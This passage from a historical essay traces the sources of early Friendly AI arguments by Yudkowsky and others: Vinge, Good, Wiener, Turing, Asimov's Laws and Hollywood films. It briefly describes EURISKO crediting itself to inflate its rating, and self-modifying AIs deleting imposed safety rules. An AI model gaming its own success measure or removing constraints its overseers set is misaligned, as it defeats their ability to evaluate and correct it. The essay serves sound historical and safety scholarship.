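The book's version history shows no sign of a late search for predecessors either. The text grew from 187 kilobytes in January 2001 to 748 in April and 909 at release. In the month before release, Yudkowsky recorded that he had split off *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, renamed and moved sections, corrected errors and added material on goal systems. Good's 1965 paper was apparently online by then, but Yudkowsky did not record adding anything because of it.

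### Turing in the glossary

Turing does appear in the glossary, as the mathematician who established what computers can and cannot compute. Under "turing-computability", Yudkowsky explained that a Turing machine can in theory imitate any modern digital computer. He then described the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given machine with a given input will eventually stop. Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve this in every case, so no digital computer can either. Yudkowsky also speculated about whether a computer could simulate the laws of physics, and admitted that he did not trust "the Turing formalism". He did not connect Turing with machines that take control.

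He advised anyone who had never heard the term to drop everything and read Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He was sending readers to a popular book for Turing's ideas, and may well have learned them from it himself. The book also discusses the imitation game, so a young reader could know a good deal about Turing without having heard of the 1951 talks.

### What Yudkowsky thought others had said

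Wiener's and Good's absence matters more in the policy chapter, because there Yudkowsky described what others had said about his problem. He wrote that "almost all existing discussion" was about Asimov Laws, restraining AIs or controlling them. He called this the adversarial attitude, since it treats the machine as an opponent. He wanted to build an AI that was Friendly because it wished to be, and thought that if it ever stopped wishing to be, its makers had already lost. He suggested that people might hold the adversarial attitude only because nobody had published an analysis that did not treat machines as human.

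In a 1960 article, Wiener described a bottle factory that ruins its owner without resenting him or wanting power. Good had written about machines' aims in 1959. Someone who remembered either text would have had an obvious exception to mention.

The passage is moderate evidence that Yudkowsky had neither text in mind in 2001. It isn't stronger because "almost all" allows for exceptions, and because Wiener also compared intelligent machines to clever slaves, so Yudkowsky could have read him and counted him among the adversarial writers. Jonah Sinick compared Wiener's article with *Creating Friendly AI* in *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, twelve years after the book came out.

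### Yudkowsky's history of the Singularity

Yudkowsky wrote a short history of the Singularity before he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*. In December 1999 a columnist in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, used the word to mean the rapid pace of change in general. Yudkowsky replied in a letter that the magazine published in March 2000, and he later reposted it in an e-mail titled *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

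Yudkowsky began with Vinge, whom he credited with first applying the word "Singularity" to the future, and quoted the passage from page 47 of *True Names and Other Dangers* that had converted him. Other people, he wrote, then tried to calculate when the Singularity would arrive. The best-known estimate, 2035, came from comparing the growth of computing power with the power of the human brain. Meanwhile, some people asked what would happen afterwards. Yudkowsky wrote that the opening pages of *A Fire Upon the Deep* show that "intelligence-enhanced minds are more effective at enhancing intelligence". He and others had then speculated, half seriously, that the process would go to infinity, and he repeated his calculation about ever faster doublings of computer speed. He thought people had later confused these ideas with any graph that rose steeply, such as that of world population.

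The letter reveals more than any other early text about where Yudkowsky thought the idea of self-improving intelligence came from. For the step in his history for which later authors cite Good, he cited the 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The letter also explains why he singled out the novel's first seven pages in the reading list a year later. Muehlhauser recognised the connection in his 2012 timeline, where he put the novel next to Good's papers under the heading of the intelligence explosion.

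Yudkowsky may still have heard of Good. The letter was about the history of the word "Singularity", which Good had not used for his intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky also left out von Neumann, whom Vinge had quoted just before Good in the 1993 essay. If Yudkowsky had read that essay by 2000, as his 1998 comments suggest, he had seen both men quoted and mentioned neither. He may have remembered them as people Vinge had quoted and seen no reason to trace the idea back beyond Vinge.

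### Essays and posts from 1996 to 2001

Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in an e-mail of 18 November 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. His summary of the essay mentions no earlier author. It describes the essay as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and gives the essay's provisional answer to the meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

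Yudkowsky introduced *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* (1998) as a set of educated guesses about life after "Vernor Vinge's Singularity", based on his own "Coding a Transhuman AI". In *Singularity debate: King James version* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a mock-biblical post from that September's discussion, the Singularity reveals itself first to Vinge.

Other people on the Extropians list also traced the idea of the Singularity to Vinge. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Finney (1998) recalled first encountering it in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, whose characters miss the Singularity and return to an Earth empty of people. Finney pointed out that advanced AI does not seem to have caused the disappearance. People had acquired something like telepathy and merged into a group mind. Finney could therefore have learned of the Singularity without learning of Good's idea of machines that design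 better machines.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* explained why enhancing people would be slower than building an AI. He argued that enhancement takes two steps, because people must first develop a technology that raises intelligence and the people it enhances must then develop a better one, while an AI that rewrites itself needs only one step. He expected the Singularity to come from AI, but thought the slower route was "great for stories", since a novelist who included a self-improving AI would need "a great big Zone" to contain it. The Zones are regions of the galaxy in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and in some of them the laws of nature prevent superhuman minds from existing. Yudkowsky used the novel's vocabulary to explain the mechanism that people now associate with Good.

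Yudkowsky (2000) used the same vocabulary in *The Singularitarian Principles*, an essay defining his movement. He described a Singularitarian as somebody who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works towards it. Under the four principles in his definition, Singularitarians should have some view of what the Singularity is, act to bring it about, treat it as a natural event that technology causes, and want it for humanity as a whole. He wrote of "Powers" and "the Transcend", both terms from Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but he did not name Vinge, Turing, Wiener or Good in the main text of the preface or of these four principles. He mentioned that an older definition of "Singularitarian" was not his own, but did not say whose it was.

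The essay also records a recent change in his views. He wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligent being would be super-ethical, and that this would mean kindness and love. "Now, with the invention of Friendly AI," he added, matters had become more complicated. He presented Friendly AI as a new invention and did not mention any earlier worries about machines' aims.

*Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* gave newcomers similar directions. It suggested starting with the paper by Vinge "that sparked thinking about the Singularity", then reading an introduction by Dani Eder and *The Low Beyond*, Yudkowsky's website, which he had named after another region of Vinge's galaxy. If the paper was the 1993 essay, anyone who followed this advice would have found Good's paragraph in the first text they read, but the FAQ evidently credited Vinge with starting the discussion.

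### How to count names in a mailing-list archive

The SL4 mailing list archive should be the best place to find casual remarks about Good, Wiener or Turing, because list members recommend books, correct one another's history and say where they first came across an idea. But counting these remarks reliably is harder than it looks.

Good's is the hardest name to search for because it is an ordinary word. *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a message Hibbard (2003) sent to SL4, uses "good" twice in its opening, in "a good starting point" and "a lot of good points", neither of which refers to the statistician. A search for only the capitalized word would still match every sentence that begins with it. It is safer to search for "I. J. Good", with and without spaces and full stops, for "Jack Good", and for "Good" next to the date of one of his papers. "Turing test", "Turing machine" and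 "Turing-computable" should not count, because people use them without thinking of Turing's views on danger. The same applies to "Asimov Laws", which had become a general label for built-in rules.

E-mail also makes counting harder because people quote the message they are answering, so one mention of Wiener can appear in ten replies. In the example above, the second "good" is Ben Goertzel's, which Hibbard had copied into his answer. Hibbard also posted to more than one list at a time. A fair count should therefore include only the sender's own words and count a cross-posted message once. It should also give the total number of messages for each year, because twenty mentions would mean something different in a thousand messages than in twenty thousand.

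Finally, someone has to read each result and record why it mentions the name. A post that recommends Good's 1965 paper, one that lists him among Turing's wartime colleagues and one that disputes his condition that the machine be docile are very different evidence. Searches for "ultraintelligent" and "intelligence explosion" would also find people who used Good's terms without naming him.

The same rules apply to the Extropians archive, whose posts were also once missing from Google. In a 2012 comment under Muehlhauser's timeline, Wei Dai explained that the site hosting the posts blocked search engines from indexing them. He set up a copy that search engines could read. Before then, a web search for early mentions of Good by Extropians would have found none on that site, however many there were.

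### An SL4 argument from 2003

Hibbard's thread gives a small sample of what such a count would find. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had criticised the Singularity Institute's guidelines for building Friendly AI. According to *SIAI critique*, he posted the criticism to SL4 and to a list about artificial general intelligence, and the institute replied. He objected, among other things, that the guidelines treated modelling the world as part of making an AI friendly. He thought any adequate theory of intelligence would already include it.

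By 26 May 2003 the argument had split into so many threads that Hibbard answered them all in one message. He began with Goertzel's remark about what really divided the participants. Some thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, because a radical insight into AI design, followed by a favourable run of self-improvement, could carry one system far ahead. The others expected a soft takeoff, in which people approached true AI gradually.

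They were disagreeing about Good's intelligence explosion, but Goertzel's summary used the term "hard takeoff" instead. Goertzel did not name Good in the passage that Hibbard quoted, and neither did Hibbard in his introduction to it. The thread shows that well-informed members of SL4 could have a detailed discussion of a question Good had raised, using their own vocabulary, though one thread is not enough to tell how often members mentioned Good or Wiener over several years.

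### Bostrom

A quotation from Turing or Good would have added nothing to the argument in Bostrom's 1998 paper on timing, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, though his academic training might have made him likelier than Yudkowsky to cite predecessors. The argument is about computer hardware and depends on physics and engineering trends. Bostrom pointed out that chips cannot double in power for ever. Even a civilisation spreading through space at a fixed maximum speed could reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually overtakes a cube. He thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, probably had little predictive value beyond about 2012.

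In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), Bostrom wrote that superintelligence may be the last invention humans ever need to make. This is very close to Good's sentence about the last invention that man need ever make, but Bostrom did not credit him there. Bostrom could have picked up the wording without reading Good's paper, because Vinge's extract included the sentence and Bostrom had commented on Vinge's ideas in 1998. The wording very probably came from Good, directly or indirectly, and a count of names would miss it.

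### The names side by side

The table shows where Vinge, Good, Wiener and Turing appear in these texts. It leaves out the notes to *The Singularitarian Principles*. "Vocabulary" means the writer used terms from Vinge's fiction without naming him.

| Text and date | Part compared | Vinge | Good | Wiener | Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of "Staring into the Singularity", 1996 | Summary of the essay | No | No | No | No |
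| *Singularity Analysis*, 1998 | Opening statement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Post on AI and enhancement, 1998 | Closing paragraphs | Vocabulary | No | No | No |
| King James parody, 1998 | Whole post | Yes | No | No | No |
| Letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, 2000 | Whole letter | Yes | No | No | No |
| *The Singularitarian Principles*, 2000 | Preface and four defining principles | Vocabulary | No | No | No |
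| *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | Opening chapters, policy chapter, reading list, end of glossary | Yes | No | No | For computability |
| *Singularitarian FAQ* | First three recommendations | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hibbard's SL4 message, 2003 | Opening | No | No | No | No |

Yudkowsky wrote the first seven. A complete count would also include his longer technical works of the period, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" and "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", and the institute's first web pages. A discussion of Good in one of them would be good evidence that Yudkowsky knew his work by that date.

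### Did people writing for the web cite anyone?

One objection is that essays and e-mails have no bibliographies, so the absence of a name from them proves nothing. Yudkowsky's habits give this some support. In *Creating Friendly AI* he refused to place his hopes in a committee of "elderly but distinguished scientists". The phrase, which he put in quotation marks, plays on Arthur C. Clarke's well-known saying about distinguished but elderly scientists, but he did not mention Clarke. He took the questions in his FAQ from years of mailing-list arguments and did not say who had asked them. In *Singularity Fun Theory* he referred to "antisphexishness routines", meaning whatever stops a mind from repeating itself mechanically. He took the word from Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* but did not name Hofstadter. The same sentence refers to *Permutation City*, Egan's novel about people who live as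 software, without naming Egan.

Yudkowsky also borrowed or reinvented one of the field's standard examples. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he imagined a sceptic describing an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The AI turns the whole solar system into computing equipment and kills everyone in the process. Yudkowsky named no source for the example. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI credits a very similar one to Minsky.

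But informality alone does not explain why Good is missing. Muehlhauser's timeline was also a web post, and it ends with 35 references, including four papers by Good and two by Turing, though none by Wiener. He could do this because he was writing a history and had research assistants. Yudkowsky's letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* was also a history, though a very short one, and it gave a page number for Vinge.

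Vinge provides the best check on the objection, because he certainly influenced Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky was writing in the same informal way throughout. Yudkowsky named Vinge in four of his seven texts in the table and used his vocabulary in two others. He named Good in none. Suppose that Good had mattered to him as much as Vinge did, and that he would therefore have named Good at the same rate, independently in each text. The chance of finding no mention of Good in all seven would be

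(3/7)⁷ ≈ 0.003,

or about three in a thousand. If he had been only half as likely to name Good as Vinge, the chance would be (5/7)⁷, or about 9 per cent. If he had been a quarter as likely, it would be (6/7)⁷, or about 34 per cent.

The real figures should be higher, because seven texts by one author are not independent. Vinge was also more likely to be mentioned, because Yudkowsky was writing about something Vinge had named, and two of the four mentions date from the year Hanson invited people to discuss Vinge's ideas. Even after generous allowance for these factors, the texts are strong evidence that Yudkowsky did not regard Good as a source comparable to Vinge. They are compatible with a smaller influence, such as a paragraph of Good's that Yudkowsky had read in Vinge's essay and absorbed without remembering who wrote it.

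The same reasoning applies to Wiener, except that Vinge had not mentioned him. Vinge had quoted Good, so Yudkowsky could easily have absorbed Good's argument while thinking of it as Vinge's. If Wiener's warning about purposes reached Yudkowsky before 2001, it came from Wiener's own writing or through someone other than Vinge. These texts contain neither Wiener's name nor any of his distinctive terms.

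## What part did science fiction play in the early arguments?

The early Friendly AI writers named novelists and film-makers much more readily than they named Turing, Wiener or Good. Yudkowsky took words and problems from science fiction, and also drew on it for mistakes to correct. On the mailing lists, people could bring up a whole scenario by mentioning a book they had all read.

### Words and plots from novels

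The glossary entry for "wirehead" in *Creating Friendly AI* draws on Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), about people who run an electric current into the pleasure centres of their brains. The Spider Robinson novel that Yudkowsky mentioned with it is *Mindkiller* (1982). The idea had some basis in laboratory research, since James Olds and Peter Milner had reported in 1954 that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current through electrodes in their brains.

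Yudkowsky applied the word "wirehead" to machines. Some people told him that any program that counts the goals it has achieved would come to care about the count instead of the goals, and would consume whole solar systems to store ever larger numbers. He called this the wirehead fallacy. He replied that a mind bound to confuse success with the indicator of success should also confuse the indicator with its own beliefs about the indicator, and so on with no obvious place to stop. His main answer was that an AI judges possible futures by its current goals. For example, an AI that wanted to cure patients would see that nobody gets better in a future where its counter increases out of control, and would treat that increase as a fault to prevent.

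Yudkowsky would very probably have covered the problem in the book, under another name, even if Niven had never written the story. He already had an example of a machine doing it, from the computer scientist Lenat. In Lenat's program EURISKO, one rule earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Yudkowsky quoted Lenat's account of this and called the general problem "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". Niven supplied a memorable name and a human parallel.

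In the same glossary, Yudkowsky passed on a suggestion for using Vinge's word "Power" in a scale of intelligence. A "transhuman" would have three or four times human capacity, a "superintelligence" perhaps a hundred or a thousand times, and a "Power" billions or trillions of times the computing power of everyone on Earth. He credited the word to Vinge but could not remember who had proposed the scale.

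He took the pronouns "ve", "ver" and "vis" for an AI from Greg Egan's novel *Distress*. He thought that "he" and "she" would encourage readers to imagine a human being, and that "it" could refer to almost anything in the previous paragraph. He also recommended Egan's novel *Quarantine* for its fair treatment of people who use brain technology to impose Asimov-style rules on a human mind.

Yudkowsky used the title of Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* to label a kind of failure, the "emergent pressures" scenario, in his glossary entry on the AI that destroys the solar system while trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis. He had given no source when he introduced that example, but in the glossary he recalled first hearing it, in slightly different words, from Marvin Minsky. So a disaster that sounds like a science-fiction plot apparently came to him from an AI researcher. Minsky is also a possible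 link to Wiener, because in 1984 he had warned about literal-minded servants using two of the stories that Wiener had used. Yudkowsky's recollection shows that at least one of Minsky's examples reached him, but not that Minsky had learned to think this way from Wiener.

### Wishes granted to the letter

Yudkowsky gave the name "Devil's Contract" to the problem of a powerful being that obeys the wording of a request but defeats its purpose. He asked readers to picture all the possible interpretations of a wish as a region of space. Interpretations that satisfy both the letter and the spirit of the wish lie near the centre, while those that satisfy only the letter lie at the edges. In the version he called diabolic, the being has desires of its own and deliberately picks an interpretation near the edge, such as turning a man who wishes for youth into a baby. In the golemic version, the being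 means no harm but does not understand what the person wanted, so its interpretation may fall anywhere in the region.

For the golemic version, he described golems that dig ditches ten miles long or polish dishes until they are as thin as paper. He admitted in a footnote that he had stolen both examples from Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy *Feet of Clay* rather than from folklore.

Yudkowsky thought that most of these tales were diabolic and therefore misleading, because they gave the machine a human grudge. He pointed out that people who decide to cross a street do not pave it over or spend the rest of their lives walking back and forth across it, so minds can evidently carry out a wish as intended. This is limited reassurance, because a person crossing a street is carrying out his own wish with human common sense, while a machine might be carrying out someone else's wish without that common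 sense. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty and proposed giving the AI the mental processes that had led a person to make the wish, rather than wording the order more carefully. Wiener had told similar stories in 1960 to warn about machines' purposes, but Yudkowsky thought they mostly made people worry about the wrong thing.

Yudkowsky closed the chapter with a page from *Feet of Clay* in which a golem named Dorfl becomes his own owner. The written words that had commanded Dorfl break apart, and he learns to say "I Will Not" in place of their "Thou Shalt Not". Yudkowsky repeated those phrases on their own after the extract. The novel gave him an image for the main idea of his book, although it may not have been the source of that idea. In his reading list, he noted a similar contrast in Raymond Smullyan's *The Tao Is Silent* between an imposed morality and one that belongs to a being's nature.

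### From Asimov's Laws to a machine that wants to be Friendly

Isaac Asimov first listed his Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and under the Third, it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a character explains that removing the First Law would make a robot's brain completely unstable, so in these stories the law against harming people is part of what keeps the machine working.

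Yudkowsky called this a pipe dream. He argued from the fact that a seed AI can read and rewrite all of its own code. Its programmers might install a rule against harming people that nothing else in the AI gives it a reason to want. When the AI reviews its parts to improve its design, it will find no purpose for the rule, and may delete it or leave it out of the next version. By contrast, if somebody replaced its fast method of sorting data with a slow one, the AI would put the fast one back, because speed helps it achieve its goals. Yudkowsky concluded that a feature will last only if the AI would eventually have invented it for itself.

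The programmers might respond by adding a second rule to protect the first, and then a third to stop the AI from thinking too hard about the second. By then, every increase in the AI's intelligence is a danger to the programmers, a situation Yudkowsky called the Adversarial Swamp.

He therefore wanted the AI to value what the rule was meant to protect. An AI that cared about people would refuse to rewrite itself into one that did not, because it would foresee that people would get hurt. He compared it to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but had no reason to want to.

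This is why Yudkowsky objected to talk of "controlling" AIs. Control makes sense if the machine already has a will that somebody must restrain. He thought people assumed this because they were used to dealing with one another. Among early humans, a person's status in the tribe affected whether they ate and had children, so people evolved to resent low status and to seize power when they could. A machine would not have evolved this way. He wrote that any programmer who started to think in terms of control should lose his "Friendship programmer's license".

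Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards, because a programming error or a stray particle of radiation might stop a Friendly machine from being Friendly. He expected the AI to agree. A young Friendly AI would recommend precautions for another new, untested machine, and since it would have no special regard for itself, it should recommend them in its own case too. He called such agreement between programmer and machine "unity of will".

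The argument works best against rules that have no connection with what the AI values, and is much less effective against a designer who makes the First Law the AI's highest goal. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, such an AI would keep the law, because dropping it would lead to injuries. He separately objected that when a programmer turns one human rule into a machine's ultimate goal, the rule loses the reasons that kept it sensible. In the same way, solving the Riemann hypothesis becomes a catastrophe if the machine values nothing else. But his own approach depends on programmers getting the AI to want the right things from the start, which is at least as hard as writing good laws. Much of the rest of the book is about how they might do it.

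Asimov had also never seriously defended the Laws of Robotics that Yudkowsky was attacking. As Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* points out, Asimov made up the Laws to drive his plots, and his stories are nearly always about robots that follow them and still go astray. Yudkowsky knew this and called the Laws a "literary device" himself. He was arguing against readers who had mistaken them for a real design.

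### Evil Hollywood AIs

Yudkowsky used the term "Evil Hollywood AI" for machines such as the agents in *The Matrix*, one of whom tells a human prisoner that humanity has become obsolete, like the dinosaurs. Yudkowsky guaranteed that no real AI would make such a speech, even one trying to exterminate humanity. People justify themselves because they evolved among others whose support they needed, and a program would not justify itself by default.

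Yudkowsky also made a mock-scholarly list of film clichés. In these films, all AIs understand spoken English, even those that disastrously misinterpret their instructions. They think at exactly human speed until somebody asks for a calculation. A good AI that turns evil acquires every negative human emotion at once, while an evil one that turns good gradually acquires the full range of human emotions. He added two clichés that he considered fairly realistic: the ship's computer that beats everybody at chess, and the newborn AI that takes over the world's computer networks in five minutes. He objected to how films depicted machines' motives but was quite willing to believe their depiction of machines' power.

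Yudkowsky thought *The Matrix* was excellent, and he discussed *Terminator 2* in some detail. In that film, a killing machine gradually becomes more human, and in the cinema version this seems to happen because it spends time with people. Yudkowsky pointed out that in one deleted scene a boy flips a switch on the machine's chip that allows it to learn, and in another he tells it to behave more like a human. Yudkowsky thought the cinema version was the better film, but he preferred the longer version's account of the machine because there it changes itself as a result of instructions.

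### The "3 Laws Unsafe" campaign

In 2004 the Singularity Institute used a Hollywood film to get attention for its own ideas. Twentieth Century Fox was due to release *I, Robot*, named after Asimov's story collection, on 16 July. In May the institute issued *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), which a blogger reposted, to ask for contributions to a website that would open at the same time as the film. The institute wanted to encourage technical criticism of Asimov's Three Laws and to "advance the Asimov tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws".

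The institute claimed to be continuing Asimov's work, whereas *Creating Friendly AI* had used his Laws as an example of the approach to avoid. Both descriptions are fair, since Asimov invented the Laws and then spent years writing about how they failed. If the institute wanted a respected predecessor in 2004, it had Asimov, whom millions of readers knew.

The institute's executive director announced the site the day before the film opened. *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004) called the constraints shown in *I, Robot* "extremely dangerous" as an approach to moral AI, and promised articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list. The institute's advocacy director, Michael Anissimov, added that technologists "such as Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy" had recently been informing the public about the issue. Joy, a computer scientist, had published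 a widely read warning about new technologies in *Wired* in 2000. The announcement doesn't mention Turing, Wiener or Good, although most newspaper readers would have known Turing's name better than Joy's.

Emerson sent the text to SL4 and to extropy-chat, a list for Extropians, and then to sites with larger audiences. Boing Boing (2004), a popular blog, printed his summary on the day of the film's release. *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, by tyleremerson and Carr on Slashdot, a news site for programmers, combined the same summary with a review of the film. Thousands of people could have first read about Friendly AI in a comment on a film.

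Some AI researchers thought the subject was premature. In a news story about the film, preserved as Protein's *Asimov's Moral Code For Robots*, Alan Bundy of Edinburgh University said that the difficulty was building a machine that could understand the Laws at all, and that this was "well beyond the state of the art". Bundy and the institute agreed that nobody could make robots safe by installing Asimov's Laws. The institute took this as a reason to start work on something better, but Bundy didn't think it was a reason to worry yet.

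### Fiction as shorthand, and Yudkowsky's objection to it

The people on these mailing lists had read many of the same novels and could refer to them to explain an idea quickly. In his reading list, Yudkowsky described a computer in Jack Chalker's Well of Souls novels as "Asimov-coerced" and could expect people to know what he meant. In 1998 he had used the Zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep* to explain why AI might outpace human enhancement.

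The habit could mislead people, as Yudkowsky discovered when someone arguing about the intelligence explosion cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most technologically advanced of the travellers in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*. Tunç did not seem especially powerful, so the person inferred that Vinge expected little from connecting brains to computers. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that, because Tunç was fictional, there was no fact about how powerful he would have been with all his equipment. His portrayal was at most weak evidence of what Vinge believed.

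Yudkowsky told this story in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, which *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* dates to 16 October 2007. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he had already used the phrase in a 2003 talk, so he had formed the objection before the institute tied its publicity to a film.

Yudkowsky complained that novelists have to choose one outcome, while an honest forecaster can say that he doesn't know or can spread his belief over several. He illustrated this with a hero who boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. Stories also favour entertaining outcomes. Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly dies out without warning,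 because they would not be much fun to watch, even though this may be much more likely than a war that human heroes win.

His more original argument is about where ideas come from. Each bit of evidence, in the mathematical sense, can halve the number of possibilities that remain, so picking one out of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely possibilities takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, only four are left, each with a probability of one in four. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed just to reduce the possibilities to a few worth discussing. A person who opens by asking whether AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is treating that scenario as one of the last four without any evidence that it belongs there. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that the discussion then turns to who would win the war, and nobody asks how many different kinds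 of mind people could build.

He thought people could treat a film as evidence even when they knew it was invented. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But when he suggested building a very clever AI, people asked him if that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the film were history.

### Does rejecting a story count as being influenced by it?

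A story can influence a writer who rejects it, if influence means changing what he argues. Yudkowsky wrote that the first two sections of *Creating Friendly AI* were meant to "clear away this debris", meaning debates over carefully worded wishes and how a machine might twist them. He devoted long passages to machines that rebel, grow selfish or resent their orders. Without Asimov and Hollywood, he would probably have begun and arranged the book differently.

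It is less clear that Yudkowsky would have reached different conclusions without science fiction. He thought films had spread these mistakes, but he did not think film-makers had invented them. In a short passage near the start of the book, he traced the stories people tell about AIs to social instincts, and then to the evolution of those instincts. On this view, people would have expected machines to rebel even if nobody had written a novel about it. He said people most often asked him whether an AI's lesser goals might overthrow its main one. That question fits his explanation because it describes a rebellion inside the machine, which is not an obvious Hollywood plot.

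Asimov may have had a deeper effect on one point. Yudkowsky repeatedly explained Friendliness by contrasting it with a law imposed from outside, and he had Asimov's Laws in mind. But he could have found the same contrast in Smullyan, and the argument about self-modifying code does not depend on it. There is good evidence that fiction determined which objections he answered, but only fair evidence that it affected his answers.

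Influence is easier to detect when writers attack a source than when they borrow from it, because they usually name what they are attacking. When Yudkowsky criticised the idea of control, he named Asimov and Hollywood. He did not name Good, although Good's requirement that the first ultraintelligent machine be "docile" would have been an obvious target.

### If the worry came from fiction, is it fiction?

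Critics of AI risk have often attributed the worry to films. In the University of Memphis's *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, a robotics researcher told colleagues that the media "and, more acutely, Hollywood" were fuelling a general fear of intelligent robots. Explaining the fear this way makes it easier to dismiss the danger itself as a film plot, especially when worried people recommend novels in their technical documents, as Yudkowsky did.

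Some critics noticed when his circle began to distance itself from the genre. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a post on a blog critical of transhumanism, quotes a reader, Jim Fehlinger, who said the "latest gambit" of hard-core futurists was to dismiss science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. The blogger took him to mean Singularitarians such as Anissimov and Yudkowsky. The complaint is partly fair, because Yudkowsky had credited a Vinge novel with showing how enhanced minds get better at enhancing minds, and had recommended it to his readers six years before the essay.

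The usual reply is that an idea's source does not settle whether it is true. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel about atomic bombs, and the following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Chain reactions are real even if the novel helped him think of them. Yudkowsky gave the same reply when he caught himself defending Tunç Blumenthal, and asked whether the issue did not have to be "argued in its own right".

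This answers the crude form of the criticism, but a better form relies on Yudkowsky's own essay. If he was right that choosing which possibilities to discuss is most of the work, it matters that a novelist did some of the choosing. A critic could accept that a self-improving AI is possible and still ask why anyone had singled it out from all the other possibilities. Szilard could answer such a question with experiments, and by 1939 physicists had shown that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. In 2001 Yudkowsky had no seed AI to test, so he relied on arguments and the real case of EURISKO, a program that had cheated on its own measure of success.

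People could examine those arguments without discussing Vinge. The claim that machines could improve themselves rapidly depends on whether machines can learn to design intelligence, and on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Hanson challenged the second assumption in 1998 with figures about engineers and computer speeds, and his objection would have been the same if Yudkowsky had found the idea in a physics journal. A fictional source does give readers a reason to look harder at whatever a novelist might have added for effect, but those additions could distort the arguments in either direction. A machine that outgrows humanity in a few days is more exciting than one that takes thirty years, so novelists may have exaggerated the speed. They also prefer wars that people can win, so they may have understated the danger.

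## Do the Friendly AI arguments show borrowing from the three?

The details of an argument can show that a writer borrowed from a source he didn't name. Five claims make up most of the early case for Friendly AI: machines will improve machines; the change may be fast; a machine may pursue the goal its makers gave it in a way they never wanted; they may be unable to switch it off; and they should therefore design its motives instead of trying to restrain it. By 1970, at least one of Turing, Wiener and Good had made some version of each claim.

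### Machines that improve machines

Good deduced that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would lead to an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines.

Yudkowsky argued for it differently. Goertzel's *Superintelligence* (2015), a long discussion of books by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, reprints the opening of "Staring into the Singularity". The essay begins with Yudkowsky's calculation about AIs that take over computer research and double their own speed. He then argues more generally that someone would find a way to raise the highest intelligence on the planet, either by programming an AI or by enhancing a human being. Enhanced humans would be better at inventing enhancements, so they would produce a second generation, who would enhance a third or build AIs. An AI could also reprogram itself to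 run faster or think better. The passage leads up to the quotation from page 47 of Vinge's collection.

Good's paragraph neither mentions enhanced humans nor includes a calculation from computer speeds. Enhanced humans are prominent in Vinge's essay, so this version of the argument is closer to Vinge's than to Good's. But the surviving copies of Yudkowsky's essay date from after 1996, so he may have revised the wording.

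In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky concentrated on machines and described the feedback as an engineer might. At some point a seed AI would understand its own source code, and the reasoning behind it, well enough to have invented it. After that, a better mind would produce a better design, which would produce a better mind. He suggested that such an AI might perceive code directly, much as people see shapes, while a human programmer has to keep track of every line. He also advised designers to assume that a self-modifying program could begin improving itself this way without general intelligence, whereas Good's deduction requires a machine that already surpasses people at everything.

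Wiener came closest to the idea of a self-improving computer when he wrote that he could foresee no definite limit to the levels of learning machines might reach. But he thought the ability "to modify itself into a new machine" was one of the human brain's advantages over machines.

All three men wrote about speed. Turing and Good expected machines to overtake people quickly, whereas Wiener worried about machines working faster than their operators, which can be a problem even if the machines never improve.

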